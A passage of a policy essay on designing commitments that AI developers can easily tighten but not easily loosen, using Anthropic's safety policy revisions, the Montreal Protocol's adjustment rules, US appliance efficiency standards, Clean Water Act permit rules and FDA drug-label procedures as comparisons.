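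The size of d depends on the safeguard. A long pause could make a company lose its place at the frontier, while a filter on biological questions probably would not. It also depends on whether safety research requires the newest models and whether rivals are less careful.

Restraint might even reduce the risk from rivals. GovAI accepts that the collective problem is real, but argues that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. In his November essay, Amodei himself says that whether humans lose control of a worrying model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

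The race argument does show that a wrong tightening can be very harmful, because a commitment that nobody can meet could stop a careful company altogether. GovAI reports that Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, claims security at level 5 of the RAND scale is not currently possible. In such a case C is large, and society should accept much more risk before insisting on the safeguard.

But a company itself suffers most of the harm from falling behind, so it is unlikely to overlook this danger when it considers tightening a commitment. It is much more likely to overstate the danger when it wants to loosen one. The race argument therefore supports allowing relaxations, but it is a poor reason to let the company approve them alone.

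### When better evidence outweighs the bias

A company that revises a rule after two years knows things that nobody knew when it wrote the rule. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy doubled one of the intervals between comprehensive assessments, from three to six months' worth of improvements to a model after its initial training. The company had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The change loosened the rule, but for a plausible reason that nobody could have been sure of in advance.

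Whether such knowledge outweighs the bias depends on how clear it is. Suppose new evidence will show that the risk of a relaxation is either 0.5 percent or 9.5 percent, with equal probability. The company would relax the rule in both cases, because both risks are below its limit of 10 percent. Society would gain 0.5 in the first case and lose 8.5 in the second, for an average loss of 4. An impartial decision-maker with the same evidence would relax the rule only in the first case, for an average gain of 0.25. Keeping the old rule whatever the evidence showed would bring neither gain nor loss, which is better for society than letting the company act on the evidence.

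Suppose the higher figure is 20 percent. The company would then decline for its own sake, and its decisions would match the impartial decision-maker's. Its bias does damage only when the risk, given the evidence, is between 1 and 10 percent.

The premise that later evidence does not usually outweigh the bias therefore depends on how often the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about biological knowledge often is, because Anthropic's quick tests cannot settle the question either way. For how often staff should repeat a test, the evidence may be much clearer and the stakes lower, so a heavy procedure would be hard to justify. This premise is the weakest of the four, because neither a changelog nor a count of relaxations shows how many of them an impartial reviewer would have approved.

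### Process that only delays

Extra procedural steps may fail to correct anything. Directors who share an interest vote together, as in the model of a seven-member board. A company can also wait until a waiting period ends and then do what it had planned.

A wait changes the company's calculation if the gain comes mainly from speed. If sixty days removed nine tenths of the gain, C would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the highest risk at which the company would ask for a relaxation would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. It would stop asking for relaxations that carried a risk between those figures. But the wait would also remove nine tenths of the gain from the relaxations that society wanted. If a relaxation were meant to last for years, a sixty-day wait would hardly reduce the gain, and the company would ask anyway.

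Amador and colleagues call a burden that benefits nobody "money burning". Under the condition that makes a simple floor best, the best rule includes no money burning. It can be worthwhile in special cases, such as a version of the model with three possible levels of need where the middle one is rare. A waiting period is money burning if nobody uses it to examine the proposal. It serves a purpose if critics find errors during the wait or a reviewer can reject the proposal.

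A harder procedure for loosening can also shift the company's bias from its decisions about the rules to its assessments of its models. If the company cannot easily change a threshold, it has more reason to conclude that its model has not reached that threshold. An escape clause can have a similar effect. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI argues that using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

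The outside check should cover judgments about whether a model has reached a threshold as well as changes to the text of the commitments. If a reviewer can stop the company from raising a threshold but has no say in whether a model has reached it, the company can still release the model without stronger safeguards by judging that it falls below the threshold.

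## How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and foams, and halons, used to put out fires. The treaty limits each country's production and consumption to a percentage of their levels in a base year, which is 1986 for these first chemicals. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals got ten extra years to meet each limit. By late 2018 the treaty had 197 parties, according to *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018) by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations.

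The parties have changed these limits at seven meetings, nearly always to make them stricter. For most of the treaty's history, though, loosening a limit has required the same vote as tightening one, and the parties have done both. An AI developer that copied this voting rule would need the same vote to loosen a commitment as to tighten it.

### Adjustments and amendments

If the treaty already lists a chemical, the parties can change its limit through an adjustment under Article 2(9), in four steps:

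1. Expert panels assess the science, technology and economics of the existing limits, at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
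4. The United Nations notifies every party, and the change normally takes effect six months later. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

No country has to ratify an adjustment. The parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The most recent ones were adopted on 9 November 2018 and took effect a little over seven months later, on 21 June 2019.

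Adding a chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which comes into force only after enough countries ratify it and binds only those that do. The parties adopted the London Amendment on the same day as the first adjustments, but it came into force in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments did. Later adjustments to the limits on chemicals added by the London Amendment bind only the countries that ratified it.

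The newest amendment, which the parties agreed to in Kigali in October 2016, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry makes HFCs to replace CFCs, and they don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Most developed countries must cut their HFC consumption to 90 percent of a baseline from 2019 and to 15 percent from 2036. The amendment lets the parties allow some countries to start at 95 percent from 2020, with the same final limit. By the meeting of November 2018, 60 of the 197 parties had ratified it.

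Extending the treaty to a new danger tightens it, but takes longer than raising or lowering an existing limit. In this respect the treaty is the reverse of a one-way rule, which makes tightening easier than loosening.

### Whether an adjustment can loosen a limit

Article 2(9) lets the parties decide on "further adjustments and reductions of production or consumption", including their scope, amount and timing. The words "further" and "reductions" suggest that the drafters expected cuts, and the treaty's ultimate objective, according to the preamble, is to eliminate emissions. But the text also seems to allow looser limits, because the drafters would probably not have added "adjustments" if every change had to be a reduction, and a change of timing can be a delay.

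The original wording left even more room to loosen limits. It referred to reductions "from 1986 levels", so a limit relaxed from 50 to 60 percent of 1986 consumption would still have been a reduction. The London Amendment deleted that phrase. In 2018 the parties settled the question in practice by using Article 2(9) to loosen a limit.

An individual country, however, faces a one-way rule. Under Article 2(11) of the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, any party may take stricter measures than the treaty requires without permission. To do less than the treaty requires while remaining a party, it has to persuade the others to adjust the limit or grant an exemption. An AI developer doesn't need other parties' agreement to loosen its own framework.

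### The second cut in the 1987 text

The original treaty contained one clause that made loosening harder than tightening. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, required CFC consumption to fall to 80 percent of 1986 levels from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998.

The second cut was a default tightening, since it would apply unless the parties decided otherwise. Cancelling it required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to account for at least two thirds of all CFC consumption. An ordinary adjustment, such as an extra cut, required the same majority, but it had to account for only half of the consumption of all the listed chemicals.

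A bloc of countries with 40 percent of consumption and no more than a third of the votes could keep the second cut but could not prevent an extra one. If all the other countries voted together against the bloc, they would represent 60 percent of consumption. That is less than the two thirds needed to cancel the second cut, but more than the half needed to add another.

| Bloc's share of consumption | Can it stop the cancellation of the second cut? | Can it stop an extra cut? |
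|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No |
| 40% | Yes | No |
| 55% | Yes | Yes |

The difference mattered only for blocs that accounted for more than a third but no more than half of consumption. A bloc with more than a third of the votes could stop either change, regardless of how much it consumed.

The clause had other gaps. It protected only one cut, and a vote to cancel that cut did not need the six months' notice required for an adjustment. The text also did not expressly prevent the parties from postponing the cut through an ordinary adjustment, which needed support from parties representing only half of consumption. A lawyer would probably say that the specific clause overrides the general one. Someone drafting a one-way rule for a company should still state in the text which clause prevails, because an executive in a hurry will look for the easier of two procedures.

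The parties never used the clause that allowed a vote to cancel the 50 percent limit. In June 1990, eight years before the second cut was due, they adopted a stricter schedule and dropped the clause. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) limits CFC consumption to 50 percent in 1995, 15 percent in 1997 and zero in 2000. The clause's history therefore provides no evidence about whether requiring a higher vote to loosen limits holds up under pressure.

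UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* also changed the vote for adjustments, replacing the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. The old test had given little weight to countries that consumed little, however many of them there were. Under the new rule, if 150 countries vote and 110 of them are developing, a proposal needs 100 votes in total, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others. Twenty developed countries can therefore block a proposal, whether it would loosen limits or tighten them, so the rule protects the two groups from each other but does not favour stricter limits.

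### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018. Some concern hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to the ozone layer, and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil.

| Meeting | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs end in 2000, instead of being halved from 1998; halons end in 2000, instead of staying at 1986 levels | Tighter |
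| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs end in 1996 and halons in 1994; two solvents end in 1996 instead of 2000 and 2005 | Tighter |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide ends in 2010; slightly lower cap on HCFCs; HCFC limits for developing countries, ending in 2040 | Tighter |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide ends in 2005 instead of 2010, and in 2015 in developing countries; wider wording for exemptions | Tighter, with one looser clause |
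| Beijing, 1999 | End dates for the extra CFCs, halons and methyl bromide that countries could still make to supply developing countries | Tighter |
| Montreal, 2007 | Developed countries' HCFC limit for 2010 falls from 35 to 25 percent of the baseline; developing countries' end date moves from 2040 to 2030 | Tighter |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses of HCFCs after 2020 | Looser |

The first two rounds of changes tightened the limits very quickly. A country that expected in 1989 to halve its CFC consumption by 1998 had learned by the end of 1992 that it had to stop in 1996. The halon ban gave countries even less time. The parties agreed to it in late November 1992, and it applied from January 1994.

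In 1997 the parties made the methyl bromide ban take effect five years sooner but also widened its exemption. In 1995 they had allowed exemptions for "critical agricultural uses". The 1997 text, which appears with the other adjustments of the 1990s in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, refers only to "critical uses". Removing one word opened the exemption to uses outside farming, such as fumigating flour mills. An item-by-item test would count the deletion as a loosening, while a net test would probably count the whole revision as a tightening because of the earlier ban.

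In 1995 the parties also lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential, the weight that the treaty gives each tonne, from 0.7 to 0.6. This did not loosen the limits, because the same weight applies to the base year, so a limit of 50 percent still allows half the base-year tonnage. Someone who classified changes only by whether a number rose or fell would have wrongly called this a loosening, since each tonne counts for less.

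The 2007 round corrected a badly designed limit. Under the 1995 schedule, developing countries had to freeze HCFC consumption in 2016 at their 2015 level, which gave them a reason to consume more before the freeze. In UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties moved the freeze to 2013 and set it at the average of 2009 and 2010 consumption. HCFC production in developing countries had been rising, which IISD (2008) links to incentives unintentionally created by the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

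Six of the seven rounds mainly tightened the limits, and the reason must be the evidence and incentives that the countries brought to the vote. The voting rule cannot explain the pattern, because since London it has required the same majorities to loosen limits as to tighten them, and a country that wanted looser limits could propose them at any meeting.

### Exemptions as a controlled way to loosen

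The treaty lets the parties exempt particular uses from a ban without changing the ban. They wrote the first exemption in 1990 for halons, which had no adequate alternative for some fire protection. The bans on CFCs, several solvents and HCFCs now have the same kind of exemption. Under each one, the parties can permit the production or consumption needed for uses they agree are essential. For methyl bromide, the uses must be "critical".

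At the November 2018 meeting, for example, a technical committee reported on critical-use requests for methyl bromide from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Mexico and South Africa. The parties then approved specific uses, each with a maximum quantity, for four of the six countries. The 2019 approvals covered strawberries and tomatoes in Argentina, young strawberry plants in Canada, and mills and houses in South Africa. The 2020 approval covered young strawberry plants in Australia.

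An exemption loosens the rules much more narrowly than postponing the ban would. The country that wants one must apply, experts who don't work for that country examine the need, and the other parties decide. Each exemption covers one use for one year, so a country that still lacks a substitute has to apply again. If nobody acts, the ban applies in full. Over time this can shrink the exemptions. At the 2018 meeting, the United States noted that the committee's workload had fallen enough to streamline its process, and Argentina agreed to give up methyl bromide in the short term.

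Methyl bromide used to treat goods in quarantine or before shipment does not count towards the treaty's limits, so countries do not have to apply for it and there is no maximum quantity. An exclusion like this takes less work to run than an exemption, but it does not push users towards a substitute.

The equivalent of a critical-use exemption would let an AI developer release one model to a named group of users for a year without one of its required safeguards. An exception written into the definition of the threshold would resemble the quarantine rule.

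### The loosening of 2018

From January 2020, developed countries had to cut HCFC consumption to zero, except for an allowance of 0.5 percent of the baseline until 2030. A 1995 adjustment had reserved this allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties relaxed this rule in two ways, set out in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. They let countries use the allowance for three more purposes: servicing existing fire protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and aerosols for treating burns. They also added an essential-use exemption to the zero limit.

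A country with a baseline of 10,000 tonnes, for example, had an allowance of 50 tonnes a year both before and after the adjustment. If it would have needed all 50 for air conditioners anyway, the new uses add nothing to its total consumption. If it needed only 30, it can now use the other 20 for fire equipment. The parties can also use the essential-use exemption to permit consumption above the 50 tonnes, and the text sets no ceiling. At the same meeting, they added HCFCs to a standing exemption for laboratory uses.

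So the adjustment was a small loosening, and the parties had planned for it. When they sped up the HCFC phase-out in 2007, they agreed to consider by 2015 whether developed countries would need essential-use exemptions. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* bases the change on a 2018 report by the treaty's technology and economics panel, which found that HCFCs were still needed in laboratories, fire protection and a few niche applications. The parties also asked the panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on whether alternatives had become available.

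The countries that asked for the change were the ones that stood to use it. The United States made one proposal, Australia and Canada made another, and Russia asked for the allowances for burn treatments and rocket solvents. But Switzerland questioned whether an allowance was the best approach, and Nigeria warned that exemptions could lead to a flood of requests. Some developing countries with very hot climates then asked to keep using HCFCs for cooling beyond 2025, a request that others called a "blank check". The meeting agreed only to examine the question.

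Nigeria's warning was partly right, since a further request arrived within the same week. But the parties granted the narrow request and did not grant the broad one, under a rule that set no special barrier to loosening. They could do this because the applicants needed the consent of countries that would gain little from the exemption. An AI company's board has no members who would gain little from loosening its commitments unless someone appoints them.

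### Why countries accepted fast tightening

Few governments would accept limits that can tighten without their ratification unless they thought they could meet them. Four features of the treaty gave them good reason to think so. At most two of those features apply to AI developers, and only in part.

Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of experts make regular assessments, and countries must base adjustments on the findings. They can disagree about what to do, but they start from the same report. The *International AI Safety Report* also collects evidence, but no framework requires a developer to base changes to its safety commitments on an outside panel's findings.

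Substitutes also made tightening easier. A manufacturer that lost CFCs could still sell refrigerators, at first with HCFCs and later with HFCs. Where no substitute existed, countries could ask for an exemption. Misuse filters in AI are similar, because a company can still sell a filtered model. For other safeguards, companies have no ready substitute to sell. If Karnofsky is right that security at RAND's level 5 is not currently possible, a rule that suddenly required it would stop development of the models it covered.

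Funding was probably the decisive feature for developing countries. The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs of compliance, and acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on this money. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because the money did not arrive can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case. The faster HCFC schedule adopted in 2007 also came with an agreement on sufficient funding, according to UNEP's *Governments Agree to Accelerated 'Freeze and Phase-out' of Ozone and Climate-Damaging Chemicals* (2007). AI developers have no such fund, so a developer that delays a model bears the whole cost of the delay.

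The Protocol used trade measures against countries that did not join. The 1987 text required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year, and the London Amendment banned exports to them as well. It also treated a country that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. A country that refused to join therefore could not profit by supplying the members' markets, and it risked losing its own supplies. Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by pointing to a similar problem, that careful developers may lose ground to careless ones. A single company cannot shut its rivals out of a market, but a government could do so by allowing only models from developers that meet a common standard.

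Even with all four features in place, the treaty's strict text did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the original chemicals, had risen unexpectedly, years after production should have stopped. China told the November meeting that it had carried out 1,172 inspections and prosecuted several companies. The United States complained that scientists outside the treaty's own institutions had found the problem. They could detect it without entering a factory because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A developer that quietly weakens the security around its model weights leaves no such trace, so outsiders would have to inspect the company to find out.

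## One-way rules in American regulation

Several American rules treat tightening and loosening differently, whereas the Montreal Protocol mostly puts both through the same vote. People who disliked the American rules have had decades to look for ways around them. Congress forbids the Department of Energy from weakening appliance efficiency standards. The Clean Water Act lets regulators weaken a pollution permit only for reasons listed in the act. A drug maker can strengthen a warning before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the change, but generally needs approval first to weaken one. The rules for nuclear power plants instead make tightening harder, because the regulator has to show that a new requirement is worth its cost.

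### Appliance standards

Congress began regulating the energy use of appliances in 1975, after the 1973 oil embargo, with labels and voluntary targets. Three years later it moved to mandatory standards. The Department of Energy missed several deadlines and in 1983 decided that none of the nine products it had to consider first needed a standard. A federal court found that decision unsupported. In 1987 Congress adopted a compromise between the appliance industry and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The new law set standards itself and barred the department from weakening them, according to the history in the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the leading judgment on the ban.

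The ban is a single sentence, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), which Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) prints in full. The Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. The ban also covers water use for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals. It has no exceptions, even for mistakes.

Other parts of the statute tend to make standards stricter. A new or amended standard must bring the largest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified. The department must also review each standard within six years and either keep it or propose a stricter one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) explains. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, argues that manufacturers who cannot lobby for a weaker standard have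 more reason to find cheaper ways to meet the current one.

The *Abraham* case concerned air conditioners. Their seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER) measures how much cooling they deliver per unit of electricity, and in 1987 Congress set a minimum of about 10 for most models. On 22 January 2001, two days after a new president took office, the department published a standard of 13, which manufacturers had to meet from January 2006. Eleven days later it postponed the rule's "effective date" without asking for public comment. In April it suspended the rule indefinitely while it considered a request from the manufacturers' association, and in May 2002 it lowered the standard to 12. For the same cooling, a unit rated 12 uses about 8 percent more electricity than one rated 13.

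The department argued that the ban did not yet protect the standard of 13. It had defined the protected minimum as a standard whose effective date had passed and for which any reconsideration requested in time was complete. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Energy and water conservation standards amendments* (2002) shows that on the same day the department copied the ban almost word for word into its own regulations, but the definition changed when the ban applied.

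NRDC, two other groups and ten states challenged the change, and the court struck down the standard of 12. It ruled that the ban applies from the day the department publishes a standard. Under the department's definition, the department controlled both events that would trigger the ban, so it could have kept the ban from ever applying by suspending or reconsidering each new standard. A company that writes a one-way rule also needs to specify when a new commitment becomes protected, and publication is a good choice because outsiders can see it.

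In 2020 the Department of Energy kept its energy and water limits for dishwashers but changed which machines they covered. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, had petitioned for a separate class of fast dishwashers, and the department created one in *Energy Conservation Program* (2020) for machines whose normal cycle takes an hour or less from washing through drying. It left the limits for this class to a later rulemaking (Department of Energy, 2020). The Appliance Standards Awareness Project (2020), which campaigns for stricter standards, pointed out that the class had no limits in the meantime. A machine with a 55-minute normal cycle, which previously had to meet the ordinary dishwasher standard, therefore no longer had to meet any.

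NRDC's *Attack on Dishwasher Standards Hurts Consumers, Environment* argued that this broke the ban. An item-by-item test would also count the change as a loosening, since a type of machine lost its limits. After another change of president, the Department of Energy (2022) withdrew the class, along with similar ones for washing machines and dryers. It said it had amended standards in the 2020 rules without checking whether the amendments met the statute's criteria.

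Several states, led by Louisiana, then sued to restore the fast classes. In their brief, which the South Carolina Attorney General published, they disputed the department's finding that the classes violated the ban. In January 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, ruled for the states. Judge Oldham (2024) called the repeal arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly reasoned through. According to Justia's summary of *Louisiana v. DOE* (2024), the department had not considered remedies short of repeal, and had ignored how well the machines performed and what people do instead of using them. If a dishwasher takes too long, for example, its owner may wash up by hand and use more water.

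The ruling concerned the department's reasons for the repeal and did not make an unregulated class lawful. The Department of Energy (2024) considered the court's points and confirmed the repeal in December, more than four years after it created the dishwasher class.

### The rollbacks proposed since 2025

In May 2025 the department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 actions on efficiency standards among them: 21 proposed rules, one request for information and two final rules. The final rules removed certain gas products from the programme and repealed a definition of "showerhead".

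For many products, the proposals would restore the level that Congress originally set. The department argues that the ban protects only that level, so the department may undo any tightening it made itself. On this reading, it could lower the standard for air conditioners from 13 back to 10, but not to 9. It also argues that the ban does not cover some of the limits on water use, or products that the department added to the programme on its own authority.

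Legal Planet raises several objections based on the statute's wording. The ban covers every "covered product", including those the department added, for which Congress never set a level. The next paragraph of the statute uses "maximum" for standards that the department sets. The statute also lets people petition for an amended standard only by showing that it would save a significant amount of energy, which makes sense only if amending means tightening.

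*Abraham* is an even bigger obstacle. The court struck down a standard of 12, well above the 10 that Congress had set, because the department had already published 13. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) notes that this precedent seems to conflict with the department's reading.

The department's position still has some legal support, though. The *Abraham* judgment quotes a 1987 Senate report, which said that new standards may not fall below "those established by the legislation", a phrase that could refer only to the levels Congress wrote. *Abraham* also doesn't bind appeals courts outside the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In the dishwasher case, the Fifth Circuit doubted that Congress had ever let the department limit the water used by dishwashers and washing machines. That doubt may help the department's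 proposals on water.

By early November 2026 the main rollbacks were still proposals. The department had proposed to rescind 17 product standards, but none of the rescissions was final, an efficiency advocate said in *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*, published by The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Lev, Hodges and Neal (2026) also wrote, in *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States*, that the department was considering cutbacks. The statute lets people petition an appeals court only after the department issues a rule, so opponents cannot yet test the main argument there. Mondaq's *Coalition of US States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* reports that some states and cities have prepared for a challenge and that consumer and environmental groups have already challenged narrower rollbacks.

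### Weaker standards without an amendment

The government has also weakened standards in ways the ban does not cover. The ban binds the department but not Congress, which in 2025 revoked the recent tightening of standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. The department can also decline to enforce a standard. A stricter standard for commercial water heaters was due to take effect on 6 October 2026, but in May the department announced that it would not seek civil penalties for equipment made before 6 October 2027.

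The government can also stop defending a standard in court. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the water-heater standard and another for household furnaces against a challenge from the gas industry. The government then told the Supreme Court that it now agreed with part of the industry's argument. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set the ruling aside and sent the case back to the appeals court, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (2026) reports. The standards remain in place while the appeals court reconsiders them.

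The ban stops the department from lowering standards, but the department has also kept them from rising by missing its reviews. In 2021 it reported that 33 of its rulemakings were late, about half the number of standards it manages.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed making its energy conservation standards harder to tighten, through changes that Foley & Lardner's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes as substantial. A stricter standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10 percent or save at least 2 quads over 30 years. A quad is roughly 1 percent of the energy the United States uses in a year. The Congressional Research Service applied an earlier, lower threshold of 0.3 quads to the 26 rulemakings completed from 2013 to 2017. That threshold would have stopped 14 of them, which together accounted for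 only 8 percent of the energy saved.

The department's announcement, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), presented the proposal as a permanent end to costly mandates. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project called it an "obstacle course" for future administrations. If the proposal succeeds, the ban on weakening standards will still protect every existing one, but few will become stricter. People who cannot loosen a rule have more reason to stop others from tightening it. Someone drafting a one-way rule for a company should therefore protect the easy procedure for tightening as well as the hard one for loosening.

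Two bills before Congress would change the ban directly. The first, which the House passed in February 2026, would let the department revoke a standard after a petition and a four-part test, and would abolish the six-year reviews. The second, from Senator Mike Lee, would allow a weaker standard on "clear and convincing evidence" that it was necessary for one of several reasons. Lee's bill would replace a flat ban with a burden of proof, but one of the permitted reasons, keeping out foreign competitors, has little to do with whether the standard was a mistake.

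Tightening a rule can also run into legal limits. In 2024 the department tightened standards for stoves and ovens through a "direct final rule", a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. Seven states challenged it, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck it down. Oldham, who also wrote that opinion, thought the procedure unsuitable because many states had opposed a similar plan the year before, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. Such limits matter less to a company, which can bind itself more strictly without anyone's agreement.

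### Water permits with listed exits

A factory or sewage works that discharges into American waters needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Permits last at most five years. Under section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, a renewed permit generally may not contain a weaker limit than the comparable limit in the old one.

When no national guideline exists yet, permit writers set some limits by their own judgment of what treatment technology can achieve. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later issues a looser guideline, section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act bars the regulator from using it to relax the permit. Permit writers base other limits on how clean the river or lake needs to be, and whether the act allows those to be loosened also depends on the quality of the water.

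Unlike the appliance ban, section 402(o) lists exceptions. A regulator may weaken a limit if:

- the plant has changed materially since it received the permit, in a way that justifies a weaker limit;
- new information has appeared that would have justified a weaker limit at the time;
- the EPA finds that a limit based on the permit writer's judgment rested on a technical mistake or a misreading of the law;
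- events outside the permit holder's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists;
- the permit holder has received one of several variances that the act provides for elsewhere;
- the permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

Even then, the new limit may not be weaker than the national guideline in force at renewal, and it may not cause a breach of the water quality standard for that river or lake.

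Suppose a permit lets a factory discharge 10 kilograms of a metal a day, and the EPA later publishes a guideline of 15. The regulator cannot raise the factory's limit to 15 just because the guideline is looser. If the factory has installed and properly run the required equipment but cannot get below 12, the regulator may raise the limit to 12. If the factory cannot get below 18, the regulator may raise the limit to 15 at most, and may have to set it lower to protect the river.

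The exception for new information is the most useful one to copy. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so a regulator cannot trigger the exception by changing its own policy. The information must also show that a weaker limit would have been right when the regulator issued the permit. An AI developer could use similar wording to allow a looser threshold when an experiment shows that the developer overestimated a danger, but not when the developer has only rewritten its testing guidelines.

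The exceptions can also allow limits to be loosened on weak grounds. Almost any permit holder can produce some new data after five years, and someone has to decide whether it would have changed the original limit. People may also disagree about what counts as "comparable". If the old permit capped a pollutant by weight and the new one caps its concentration, the regulator has to decide how to compare them, because which cap is stricter depends on how much water the plant releases.

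*Citizens for a Better Environment v. Union Oil* (1996) concerned whether an enforcement order could relax a permit. The company's refinery near San Francisco Bay faced new limits on selenium, a toxic element. After a dispute with refiners, the regional water board issued an order postponing the deadline for meeting them. Union Oil argued that the order had changed its permit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because the board had not followed the procedure for modifying a permit. The original limits therefore still applied, and an environmental group could sue the company for exceeding them.

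### Drug warnings

Under 21 CFR 314.70, a drug maker usually needs FDA approval before it changes a prescription drug's label, which lists the drug's uses, dosage and risks for doctors. But the maker may make the label more cautious as soon as the FDA has received its application, under a provision for "changes being effected". It can add or strengthen a warning or an instruction that makes the drug safer to use, or delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and can reject it.

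A drug maker that discovers a new heart risk can warn doctors at once. If it later decides that the warning overstates the risk, it must apply to the FDA to remove the warning and keep it in place while the agency considers the evidence. This is the closest match in American regulation to a rule that would let an AI developer tighten its safety framework immediately but require outside consent to loosen it.

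*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a company that had not used the shortcut. In 2000, Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician gave her Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, Phenergan, by IV push, which delivers the drug into a vein all at once. Some of it got into an artery, she developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her right forearm. A jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against IV push and awarded her more than $6 million.

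Wyeth told the Supreme Court that it could not have obeyed both Vermont law and the FDA, which had approved the existing label. The Court ruled against Wyeth 6–3 because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval and had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. The Court wrote that the "manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and amputation.

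The case shows that permission to tighten does little unless something pushes the company to use it. For Wyeth, the push came from the risk of being sued by patients. (Since 2007 the FDA has also had the power to order a stronger warning.)

However, a company that fears lawsuits may add warnings about remote risks, which make the serious warnings harder to find. Too many warnings may also scare patients away from a drug that would help them. Justice Alito, who dissented in *Wyeth*, argued that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, whereas a jury sees only the patient the drug harmed.

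The regulation limits excessive warnings. Since 2008, companies have been allowed to use the shortcut only for "newly acquired information", such as fresh reports of harm or a new analysis of old data that reveals a greater risk than the FDA knew about. The evidence must also meet the FDA's standard for a causal link between drug and harm. Most changes to the "Highlights", the summary at the top of a label, still need FDA approval first.

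Generic drug makers fall outside the scheme. Their labels must match the original brand's, so they cannot strengthen a warning on their own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients therefore could not sue them for inadequate warnings. A patient's right to compensation could depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen warnings on their own, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

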